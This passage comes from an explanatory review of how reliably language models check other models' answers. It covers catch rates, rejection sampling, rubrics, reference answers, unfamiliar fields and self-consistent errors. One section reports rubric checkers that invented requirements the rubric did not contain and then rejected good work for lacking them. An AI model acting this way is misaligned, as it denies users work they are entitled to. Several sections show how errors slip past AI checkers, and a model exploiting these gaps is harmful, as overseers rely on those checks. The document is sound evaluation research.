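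How often this happens depends on which model wrote the answer. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models, 14 open ones and GPT-4o, answer each of 4,444 problems 64 times. The problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Every model then judged samples of answers from all 15, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers where possible. To compare fairly how often each model's errors were caught, the researchers measured catch rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

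Stronger models made errors that were harder to detect. In mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The share of correct answers it accepted changed far less. Two models that reason at length before answering showed the same pattern more weakly.

One of the examples shows why weak authors are easier to catch. Two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. The correct probability is 13/18. The checker only had to notice the contradiction. Stronger authors tend to miss a case early and then carry the mistake through consistently. Zhou and colleagues had another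 model label 98,782 wrong answers, and found that contradictions, arithmetic slips and missing final answers became rarer as the authors improved. That fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that explanations from more accurate models do less to expose wrong answers.

A better author can therefore leave as many missed errors as a weaker one. The weaker author in the table is the one from the earlier worked example. Both authors produce 10,000 items, and the checker accepts 95% of each author's correct items.

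| | Weaker author | Better author |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong items | 1,000 | 400 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 50% |
| Errors caught | 800 | 200 |
| Missed errors | 200 | 200 |
| False alarms | 450 | 480 |
| Escape rate | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Verifier gain | 7.7 points | 1.9 points |

The better author makes 60% fewer errors, yet people who use the accepted work encounter just as many. The reviewers who handle rejections are worse off, because only 29% of the rejected items are actually wrong, compared with 64% for the weaker author. Reviewers who find that most rejected items are correct may stop reading them carefully.

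Qwen2.5-72B missed 32% of the weak author's errors and 83% of the strong author's. If those rates held for a whole stream of work, switching to the strong author would reduce the number of missed errors only if the strong author made fewer than about 39% as many errors as the weak one.

### Mistakes made while re-solving the problem

Checkers often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are checking. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which share a colour, and the bags end up alike if he returns either of those two, so the probability is 1/3. GPT-4o, as the checker, accepted that there were six possible outcomes and two favourable ones, but it gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected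 the correct solution.

This kind of mistake helps explain how problem difficulty affects checking. Gupta and Joshi report that the checker in Zhou and colleagues' data rejected 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. In 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, the checker had made an error in its own solution. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often ordinary models caught errors, though the two long-reasoning models caught more on easier problems. Harder problems therefore mainly make a checker reject more correct answers, while the errors it misses depend more on the answer's author than on difficulty.

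A checker that re-solves the question can also miss an error by reaching the same wrong answer as the author. Suppose a checker always gets a three-option question wrong and accepts only answers that match its own. It rejects every correct answer. When the author is also wrong, both have picked from the same two wrong options, so the checker accepts the error half the time if it chooses at random. Its balanced accuracy is 25%, below the 50% of a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50% on hard verbal-reasoning questions, some of which had only three options. With ten options, random wrong choices would match only one time in nine, but models often favour the same wrong answer.

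### Solving skill and checking skill

In Zhou and colleagues' study, better solvers were on average better checkers, as expected given how often checkers re-solve the problem. The relationship was strongest for problems of medium difficulty, with correlations above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, where only 10% to 30% of answers were right, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, with little gain from better solvers. A model can also be able to solve a problem and still miss what is wrong with someone else's argument. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly everything, but their checking scores differed by about 10 points.

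Kong and colleagues found the same split between solving problems and catching errors in much stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored nearly three times as high as gpt-oss-120b at writing undergraduate proofs, but caught no more errors. A team that picks its checker from a leaderboard of problem-solving scores could easily pay for skill that does not help it catch errors.

Using a stronger model to write the answers may not help much either. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B initially scored 10.3 points higher than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points. GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's errors, and the strongest answer-writing models gained least from the check.

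*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at checking than at solving the same tasks. When questions have a single right answer, such a model would check more accurately if it ignored the author's reasoning, solved each question afresh and accepted only a matching answer. Suppose it solves a share *p* of the questions. It would then accept about a share *p* of the correct answers. It would also reject at least a share *p* of the wrong ones, because a wrong answer can't match when the model has solved the question correctly. Its checking accuracy would therefore be at least about *p*, the same as its accuracy at solving. The argument doesn't carry over to programs or proofs, where two correct pieces of work can look entirely different.

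Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, conclude the opposite, that models recognise invalid reasoning more reliably than they produce valid reasoning. Their models judged whether a statement followed from a short clinical description, on 80 items of four types. A checker then audited each answer against written rules for that type. One rule requires a comparison group for any claim that a drug works, so a report that lists only mild side effects can't support such a claim.

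The published numbers only weakly support that conclusion. The checker's accuracy equals the accuracy of the initial answers in all 32 combinations of model, item type and set-up. A checker that accepted every answer would get the same score, though a copying error in the tables would also explain the match. The checker appears to beat the solver only when compared with the revised answers, and revision had made some of those worse. In one set-up, DeepSeek R1's accuracy on questions about clinical risk fell from 100% to 50% after revision.

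*Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (Wu and Yao, 2025) provides better evidence that checking can be easier than solving. The researchers gave models a proposed answer and asked them to check it before solving the problem. For mathematics problems the proposed answer was always 1, which carried no useful information. The models still solved more problems than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, though they wrote roughly 20% to 50% more text. In one example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. People and models are prone to answer, wrongly, that the ball costs 10 cents. A model that first checks a price of $1 for the ball finds that the bat would cost $2 and the total would be $3 instead of $1.10. It has then written out both conditions that the correct answer must meet.

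As with factoring, a quick calculation can test the proposed answer, but it can't test a long proof or a change to a large program. The gains were smaller on graduate-level science questions, which depend more on knowledge. Lu and colleagues likewise found that mathematical and logical tasks benefit most from checking. Written rules like those in the clinical study make a task more like the bat-and-ball problem, since they specify which condition to test.

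### Repeated sampling against the same checker

In rejection sampling, the author model generates answers until the checker accepts one. This produces more correct answers, but each new attempt is also another chance for the checker to accept a wrong one.

Consider a checker that catches 80% of errors and accepts 95% of correct answers. On easy problems, where the author is right 90% of the time, 98% of accepted answers are correct. On hard problems, where the author is right 5% of the time, only 20% of accepted answers are correct. With 1,000 problems of each kind and one attempt at each, the checker accepts about 875 answers to easy problems and 238 to hard ones, and 19% of all accepted answers are wrong. If the author can make up to ten attempts at each problem, stopping when an answer is accepted, nearly every easy problem and 93% of the hard ones get an accepted answer. Correct accepted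 answers rise from about 900 to 1,160, but wrong ones rise from 210 to 770, or 40% of all accepted answers.

The attempt number is therefore evidence of whether an accepted answer is correct. In this example, 19% of answers accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with about 80% of those accepted on the tenth. If a system passes on only the accepted answer, its users can't tell how many attempts failed before it.

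The errors a checker misses are also disproportionately subtle. Suppose an author makes 900 plain errors and 100 subtle ones, and the checker catches 98% of the plain errors and 10% of the subtle ones. It catches 89% overall, but misses 18 plain errors and 90 subtle ones. Subtle errors are a tenth of all errors but five-sixths of the missed ones. Running the same checker again on the accepted work would catch only about a quarter of the remaining errors, even if its second verdict were independent of its first.

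Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, saw a related effect in small models. Their checker ranked partial solutions at every step and kept only the most promising. With one finished solution per problem, this generally beat plain sampling, in some tests by more than 20 points. With 32 solutions, the share of problems with at least one correct solution was about 5 to 30 points lower than with plain sampling. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the checker had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. Discarding correct solutions is different from missing errors, but both come from relying repeatedly on the same imperfect ranking.

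Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the limit on accuracy depends on how many correct answers a checker still accepts when it is strict enough to let almost no wrong ones through. Tests that use little computation can't predict this, so a checker that looks good over three attempts may do badly over a hundred.

### Rubrics and step-by-step checks

A rubric lists the criteria that the work has to meet, and the checker can judge them one at a time, as Fox and colleagues' checkers did with their lists of facts. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that explicit criteria made checking more accurate. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) judged agents' work on separate criteria, used a finer scoring scale and repeated each evaluation. Together, these changes gave the best results to date on tasks in coding, robotics and medicine.

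Each criterion can also have its own checker. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used four checkers, each for one common flaw in a solution.

| Flaw the checker looks for | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| A general claim that rests on a few example values | 91% |
| A gap in the logic | 96% |
| An unjustified numerical approximation | 96% |
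| An error in a calculation | 71% |

Models' accuracy fell by up to 65.5 points when a solution had to pass all four checks as well as reach the right answer. Many of their right answers evidently rested on unsound steps, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain because the result for calculations was weak. Oddly, arithmetic was the hardest flaw to judge, even though an ordinary program could check most of it.

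Naik and colleagues looked for instructions that would stop a checker from copying or repairing faulty steps. One of the most effective used the checker's habit of filling gaps to find them, by telling it to repair the proof openly and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. With the strictest single instruction, gpt-oss-120b correctly identified only 108 of 140 known errors, while a set of 12 instructions together caught nearly all of them. But the researchers had tuned the set on those same errors, and some of the instructions made the checker reject up to 37% of correct proofs. For practical use they chose a milder combination of 12 checks and accepted a proof if at least eight passed it. On one set of proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, from 75.5% to 85.2%.

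An instruction to check proofs strictly, step by step, brought missed errors close to zero for most models, but the models also rejected so many correct proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a checker going line by line may object to an apparent gap that a later part of the proof closes. Kong and colleagues' experts avoided this by reading the whole proof before deciding which errors were fatal and which a small correction would fix. A checker could likewise list every objection first, then decide which ones break the argument.

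Kong and colleagues built a checker along these lines. They trained a model on about 2,000 expert-marked proofs and rewarded it for giving both the right verdict and the right reason. The checker reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. If a single reading caught 40% of errors and rejected 5% of valid proofs, eight independent readings would catch 98% of errors and reject 34% of valid proofs. Readings by the same model aren't independent, so both real figures would be lower. On proofs held back from training, the checker scored 82.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines performance on valid and invalid proofs, well ahead of GPT-5.5.

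Better instructions alone have not stopped checkers from missing more of the errors that strong authors make. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their study with two other prompts, one that asked for a step-by-step check and one that told the checker to solve the problem first. Qwen2.5-72B still caught fewer errors from stronger authors under both prompts. Many models also still struggle to find the exact faulty step. *Hard2Verify* (2026) tested 29 checkers on leading models' answers to recent, open-ended mathematics questions. Human annotators had spent over 500 hours marking those answers step by step. With a few exceptions, open models did worse than closed ones.

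A checker can also misapply a good rubric. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined wrong verdicts by leading models on coding and research tasks. Some checkers treated partial evidence as proof that the work met a whole criterion. Others added requirements that weren't in the rubric, such as particular wording, and rejected good work for lacking them. Splitting a criterion with several parts into separate criteria should help with the first problem, because the checker then has to find evidence for each part.

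A rubric cannot penalise something that none of its criteria cover. *RubricRobustness* tested this by altering answers in HealthBench and WildBench, two widely used tests that score answers with rubrics. Scores fell sharply when the researchers reversed the meaning of sentences. But when they added irrelevant material, they often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by a quarter.

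## Checking work in unfamiliar domains

Language models are trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, but in other fields a checker may be unable to do the task itself or identify which errors are typical. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes an accounting question that shows what can go wrong. A firm leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The question asks for the 2023 expense. International accounting rules let a firm spread the cost of low-value leased items evenly over the lease. The expense for the nine months in 2023 is therefore $7,875 of the $21,000 total, although the firm paid only $3,000 that year.

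Suppose the author model answers $3,000. A checker without accounting knowledge may be unable to work out the right figure. If it hasn't learned that people often confuse payments with expenses, it won't look for that mistake. It may apply a rule from a more familiar setting, such as household budgeting, where a cost is whatever one has paid. If it has no other grounds for rejecting the answer, it can only judge whether the answer is fluent and looks like an accountant's work.

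### When the checker cannot answer the question

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much a checker's verdicts depend on whether it can answer the question. They had six models answer 200 questions, 160 on business and finance and 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 answers right or wrong. Five of the six models then served as checkers, so the researchers knew which questions each checker had answered correctly.

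They reported agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of verdicts that match and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. In the test below, the checker saw one right and one wrong answer and had to pick the better one. For reference, it had no answer, its own answer to the question, or a correct answer written by a person.

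| Checker | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own answer | Could answer: human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own answer | Could not answer: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

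Each checker did better on questions it could answer, and worse on those it couldn't, when it worked from its own answer. A human reference helped most on the questions the checker had got wrong. With a human reference, GPT-4o did almost as well on these questions as on the others, so its low agreement without one came mostly from not knowing the answer. These questions are presumably also harder, which might explain some of the low agreement.

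The pattern was similar when checkers graded one answer at a time. On questions it had got wrong itself, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.21 without a reference and 0.67 with a human one. If chance agreement were 50%, it would have matched the analysts on 60.5% and 83.5% of answers, respectively. GPT-4o's kappa over all questions was 0.48, which doesn't show how poorly it graded answers to the questions it couldn't answer.

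A good reference can sometimes make up for a weaker checker. When grading single answers, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 with its own answers. When choosing between two answers, GPT-4o still did better, at 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56. Today's best models are well ahead of both and could answer many of the same questions. Their grading probably still depends on knowing the answer, but the problem would appear on harder questions.

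Human references take a long time to produce. Each business and finance question took about an hour to create. It takes less work to have a model write the reference and a person confirm it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, using its confirmed answers as references gave a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human references, a difference that could be due to chance. Confirmation is important because Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 model-written references they took from MT-Bench, a widely used test, were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error.

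### References that are wrong, or that the checker does not believe

Krumdick and colleagues also gave checkers deliberately wrong references. Kappa was 0.21 with these references, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.50 with a reference from a different question. The checkers mostly erred by rejecting correct answers that didn't match the wrong reference.

In Yeadon and colleagues' physics experiment, checkers missed errors when the false reference matched the author's wrong answer. The effect of a wrong reference therefore depends on where its mistake came from. An independent mistake makes the checker reject good work, but the checker will tend to accept an error if the author and the reference share a source, such as the same outdated manual.

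Models sometimes ignore the reference answer they are given for grading. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took factual questions with known answers and replaced each reference answer with a different name or term of the same type. They told 13 models to grade strictly by the reference supplied, and had each model judge one answer that matched the new reference and one that matched the original. A model that followed the instruction would score 100%, and one that rejected everything would score 50%. A model that graded entirely by its own knowledge would score 0%, because it would accept the original answer and reject the new one.

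The results below are for school-level science questions with a randomly chosen replacement.

| Checker | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with extended reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity does not solve the problem. That fits their comparisons of larger and smaller models within a family, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, and extended reasoning removed most of the loss for Qwen3-30B. The weakness seems much smaller in models that reason before they answer, but prompting the other models to reason step by step did not resolve it.

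The loss appears to come from a conflict with what the model already believes. It almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the checker's mistaken belief. The loss was larger when the replacement was a famous person, about whom the model presumably has stronger associations. Plausible replacements caused smaller losses than random ones, and on one set Llama 3.3 70B lost only 0.2 points.

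This helps reconcile the result with Yeadon and colleagues' finding that checkers readily accepted false answers to hard physics questions. A checker without a confident answer of its own tends to follow the reference even when it is wrong, and real mistakes in references are usually plausible. A checker with a confident answer is more likely to overrule the reference. This helps if the reference is wrong, and Krumdick and colleagues saw a few such cases, but it does harm if the reference is right and the checker's answer is out of date, for example after a change in the law. Someone who updates a reference should therefore test the checker on the items whose answers changed.

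### Which fields are still unfamiliar

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets for testing checkers in fields that demand expertise. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language whose grammar follows formal logic. Very little text exists in Lojban, so it is a good test of checking in an unfamiliar subject. Experts confirmed the correct solutions and marked the errors in the flawed ones. Each error was serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong. For some datasets, models inserted the errors, and experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote the results.

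Because the errors are marked, evaluators can tell whether a checker rejected a solution for the right reason. In an unfamiliar field, a checker could reject half the flawed solutions by guessing, and evaluators who counted only its verdicts would credit it with some skill. The leading models of early 2025 varied widely in how well they found the flaws, and on some of the datasets human experts did better than every model.

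Those scores are now out of date, and some very specialised fields are now familiar to the best models. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, describes a test of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialities would need much longer. GPT-6 Astra, which had access to the literature and could run its own calculations, got 98% of the final answers right at under $3 per problem.

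Each of those problems has a single answer, so the model should also judge about 98% of proposed answers correctly by solving the problems itself. A physicist from a neighbouring field could not match that in a reasonable time. It is much harder to say what the best models can check when experts have to weigh an argument, as in law or research planning.

### A procurement-law exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates for membership take a knowledge test and then write a judgment on a practice case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the 2025 exam, and the official committee marked the models' judgments. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to mark the same judgments, giving it the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

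| Author of the judgment | Committee: legal provisions | GPT-4o: legal provisions | Committee: language (of 10) | GPT-4o: language (of 10) | Committee: total (of 100) | GPT-4o: total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 85 |

A pass required 50 points and no fundamental errors. The committee would have failed all three judgments, and GPT-4o would have given them all high marks. GPT-4o's scores for language were close to the committee's on two of them, but for the use of legal provisions it gave 28 points each time and the committee gave none. One judgment cited an article that doesn't exist, and another addressed a legal problem that wasn't in the case. The judgments looked so professional that even the committee members found them convincing at first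 glance and noticed the faults only when they read closely.

GPT-4o graded legal judgments poorly even when it was given the correct analysis, whereas human-written references had made the checkers in Krumdick and colleagues' test much more reliable. The difference is probably due to what the checker has to compare. For a finance question, it only has to see whether the answer matches a figure such as $7,875. A legal judgment can differ from the correct analysis in many acceptable ways, so the checker has to know which differences matter, and that takes much of the expertise needed to write the analysis.

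Three scripts are too few to show how often such a gap occurs. GPT-4o was also already an old model at the time, and a current one would probably mark more accurately. The committee knew that models had written the judgments, which may have made it harsher, although its members said the faults were too obvious for this to matter. Harshness also can't easily explain why GPT-4o put the three scripts within 5 points of each other when the committee's marks were 29 points apart.

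### Judging research proposals

Much stronger models have had similar trouble judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Such judgments will matter more as AI agents take on more research. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), who built a set of 1,099 real proposals to test models on a similar task, warn that without a reliable way to screen proposals first, agents could carry out flawed methods on a larger scale.

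Baig and colleagues had a model write 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart on a scale of 1 to 5. Researchers outside that discussion favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

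The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs. The average was about 52%, and the lowest score, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 41%. Guessing would give 50%. On 92 pairs, luck alone could easily produce any score between about 40% and 60%, and if 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. The top score is therefore weak evidence of skill. Fable 5's rise from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer is slightly better evidence, with a similar rise when it scored proposals one at a time.

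Newer models were not always better judges. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56%, while Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, scored 51%.

The experts' preferences may also be wrong. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The 77% figure therefore applies to the clearest cases, and it depends on which pairs the test includes. If Baig and colleagues had removed surplus pairs at random, the figure could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the models used little reasoning and could not search the web.

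The reasons for the experts' disagreements suggest what a newcomer to the field would lack. In 23% of cases, the experts had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. In 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. Little of this is in the proposal, so a checker can't recover it by reading more carefully.

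Models do much better when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a separate coding agent ran the experiments and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). *TasteVal* and *TASTE* used different models and measured different things, and a model could disagree with ten researchers and still have good judgment. But a model that misjudges an idea in *TasteVal* sees the experiment fail and can change course, whereas in *TASTE* it has to judge the idea from the text alone.

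### Confidence outside the checker's competence

The available measurements give little reason to rely on checkers being less confident in fields they don't know. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o gave high marks for legal provisions to all three judgments, with no sign that any was harder for it to assess. On *TASTE*, models estimated the probability that the experts preferred one of two proposals. Reversing the order of the proposals changed this estimate by up to 25 percentage points, so a stated 65% could become 40% even though the proposals were the same. The models whose estimates shifted most also tended to be the least accurate.

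Human experts can have the same problem. Baig and colleagues recorded how confident each researcher was and how often other researchers agreed.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |

Strong confidence was almost uninformative before the discussions but a useful signal afterwards, perhaps because a colleague had pointed out a misread passage or an overlooked paper. The groups are small (65 to 174 comparisons each), so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that confidence is more informative when it remains after a challenge from someone who knows the field.

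When a model works alone, a team can't rely on the model's stated confidence without comparing it, separately for each field, with how often the verdicts are right. A checker that reports 90% confidence may be right 90% of the time in code review but far less often in procurement law.

### Checklists, sources and specialist checkers

A checklist written by experts can point a checker to errors it would not otherwise look for. On *TASTE*, 15 of the 19 models scored higher when given the rubric that the human researchers had used. But the average rose only from about 47% to 52%, which is roughly chance. Adding examples of the experts' past verdicts helped some models and hurt others. With both the rubric and the examples, Kimi K3 reached 66%, while Claude Opus 5 fell to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often took crude shortcuts from the examples, such as judging by which techniques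 a particular researcher liked.

Models also failed to follow parts of the rubric. They were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on that criterion. Accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 points when Baig and colleagues removed the question from the input. There were only 18 such pairs, so the gain is about three pairs. If the result holds up, removing distracting information from the input works better than instructing the model to ignore it.

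Checklists work best when each item has a definite answer in the documents. Karp and colleagues asked models about the formal requirements of 101 real appeals, such as whether the appellant had paid the right fee and notified the other side. GPT-4.1 answered the yes-or-no items with 98.6% accuracy on average. High accuracy is easier to reach when faults are rare, and only 4% of the appeals were late, but GPT-4.1's average F1 was also high, at 97.3%. The same model's own judgment scored 37 out of 100, so a model may check the paperwork well even if it can't be trusted with the legal argument.

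Another remedy is to supply the checker with sources from the field. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that general-purpose models often miss differences between legal systems unless they receive detailed context. Karp and colleagues tested this remedy on the exam's knowledge questions, using a program that searched Polish law and past rulings and gave the model what it found. On questions from earlier years, GPT-4.1 scored 77.9% without sources and 88.4% with their most elaborate search. On the 50 questions in the 2025 exam, the same search raised its score only from 72% to 74%, while a simpler search that included the answer options in the query raised it to 84%. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 54% with the same retrieved text.

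These scores measure answering questions, not checking answers, but a model that can answer more questions should also catch more errors in other answers. The benefit varies between models and exams, so a team has to measure it on its own material. Sources can also introduce the kind of mistake they are meant to prevent. The search sometimes returned similarly worded provisions from a different statute, and the models cited them as if they applied. If the search tool recorded which statute each passage came from, the checker or a simple program could reject passages from statutes that don't govern the case.

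Some evidence supports using specialist checkers, though most of it comes from fields that models already know well. One example is the proof checker that Kong and colleagues trained on expert-marked proofs. But Bielik, a model trained mainly on Polish text, did worse than GPT-4.1 on most of the formal requirements. It was the best model at identifying whether allegations had been dismissed, which Karp and colleagues describe as mostly a matter of language. Knowing Polish evidently wasn't enough without knowing Polish procurement law. A specialist checker needs examples of the errors that occur in the field, and only experts can reliably label those.

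### A "cannot judge" verdict

If none of these remedies is available, the checker can decline to give a verdict. This helps only if it declines on the right items. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 items come from a familiar field and 3,000 from an unfamiliar one, and 10% of the items in each field are wrong. The checker accepts 95% of correct work in both fields, but catches 80% of the errors in the familiar field and only 30% in the unfamiliar one.

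| Policy | Items left undecided | Missed errors | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge everything | 0 | 350 | 3.9% |
| Decline 3,000 items at random | 3,000 | 245 | 3.9% |
| Decline the 3,000 unfamiliar items | 3,000 | 140 | 2.3% |

A checker that declines items at random misses fewer errors only because it accepts less work, and the work it accepts is no more reliable than before. Declining the unfamiliar items instead removes the errors that the checker is worst at catching. In both cases, someone else has to judge the 3,000 undecided items.

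*TASTE* provides the best measurement of this kind for expert judgment. After discussion, the human researchers in the study agreed with other researchers on 49% of all comparisons, and on 68% of those where they had reported strong confidence. But only 65 of the 353 comparisons met that standard, so filtering by confidence discarded more than four-fifths of the verdicts. Before discussion, the same filter raised agreement only from 53% to 59%. The automated checker VeriCUA could also abstain, but it did so when it lacked evidence, which is easier to recognise than a lack of expertise.

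A checker's own judgment of its limits is unreliable, so it is safer to set those limits from outside. Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest a way to do this for questions with definite answers. A team can give the checker sample questions from each field, without showing it any proposed answers, and have an expert mark its answers. In fields where the checker often fails, the software returns "cannot judge" unless a confirmed reference answer is available, however confident the checker is. For work without definite answers, such as legal arguments and research proposals, the team has to compare the checker's verdicts with those of experts. It should first measure how often the experts agree with each other, because a checker can't be expected to match a standard that the experts don't share.

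## When author and checker make the same mistake

Even a checker that knows a field well passes some wrong answers, and these may be the same ones the author model tends to produce. When both models make the same mistake, they agree, so nothing prompts anyone to look again. The risk is clearest when a model checks its own work, which is already common in software.

### A model checking its own work

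A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Many error detectors collect several answers to the same question and treat variation among them as a warning sign. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors this method misses. They call a wrong answer self-consistent if the model gives it with the randomness switched off and all 15 further answers, generated with the randomness on, have the same meaning.

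Suppose a model answers 100 questions. For 6 of them, it repeats the same wrong answer every time it is asked, and on 20 others it goes wrong a fifth of the time. On average it makes 10 errors, 6 of them self-consistent. Asking every question a second time exposes about 3 of the other 4, because the second answer usually differs from the first. Asking 15 more times exposes nearly all 4, but none of the self-consistent errors.

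Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine models of very different sizes, using trivia and science questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Repeating a question therefore reveals a smaller share of the errors in larger models.

The researchers then tested four kinds of detector. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the science questions. Each score is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 0.5.

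| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation among repeated answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability the model gave to its own wording | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The variation detector did no better than guessing on self-consistent errors. Those errors show no variation, while some correct answers do, so the detector can rate those correct answers as more suspicious than the errors.

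A different model is more useful here, because self-consistent errors are often specific to one model. Qwen2.5-7B made 952 of them on the science questions. Of five other models, Qwen2.5-14B repeated the most, at 28.7%, and Llama 3.1 70B repeated 15.9%. On the trivia questions, the other models repeated between 5% and 14%. But these figures understate how many errors a second model would miss as a checker. They count only questions on which the second model gives the same wrong answer in all its own attempts, and a checker may also accept a wrong answer because it lacks the information to reject it.

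*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) reports an older, well-known experiment that found a different problem with self-checking. The researchers tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on puzzles and planning problems. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it, and tried again after seeing its own criticism, until it accepted a solution or ran out of rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of a program that is always correct on these tasks.

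| Task | Correct at first attempt | Correct after self-critique | Correct with the program's verdicts | Correct solutions that GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (make 24 from four numbers) | 5% | 3% | 36% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring (no linked points share a colour) | 16% | 2% | 38% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld (plan how to stack blocks) | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15.5% |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97.1% |

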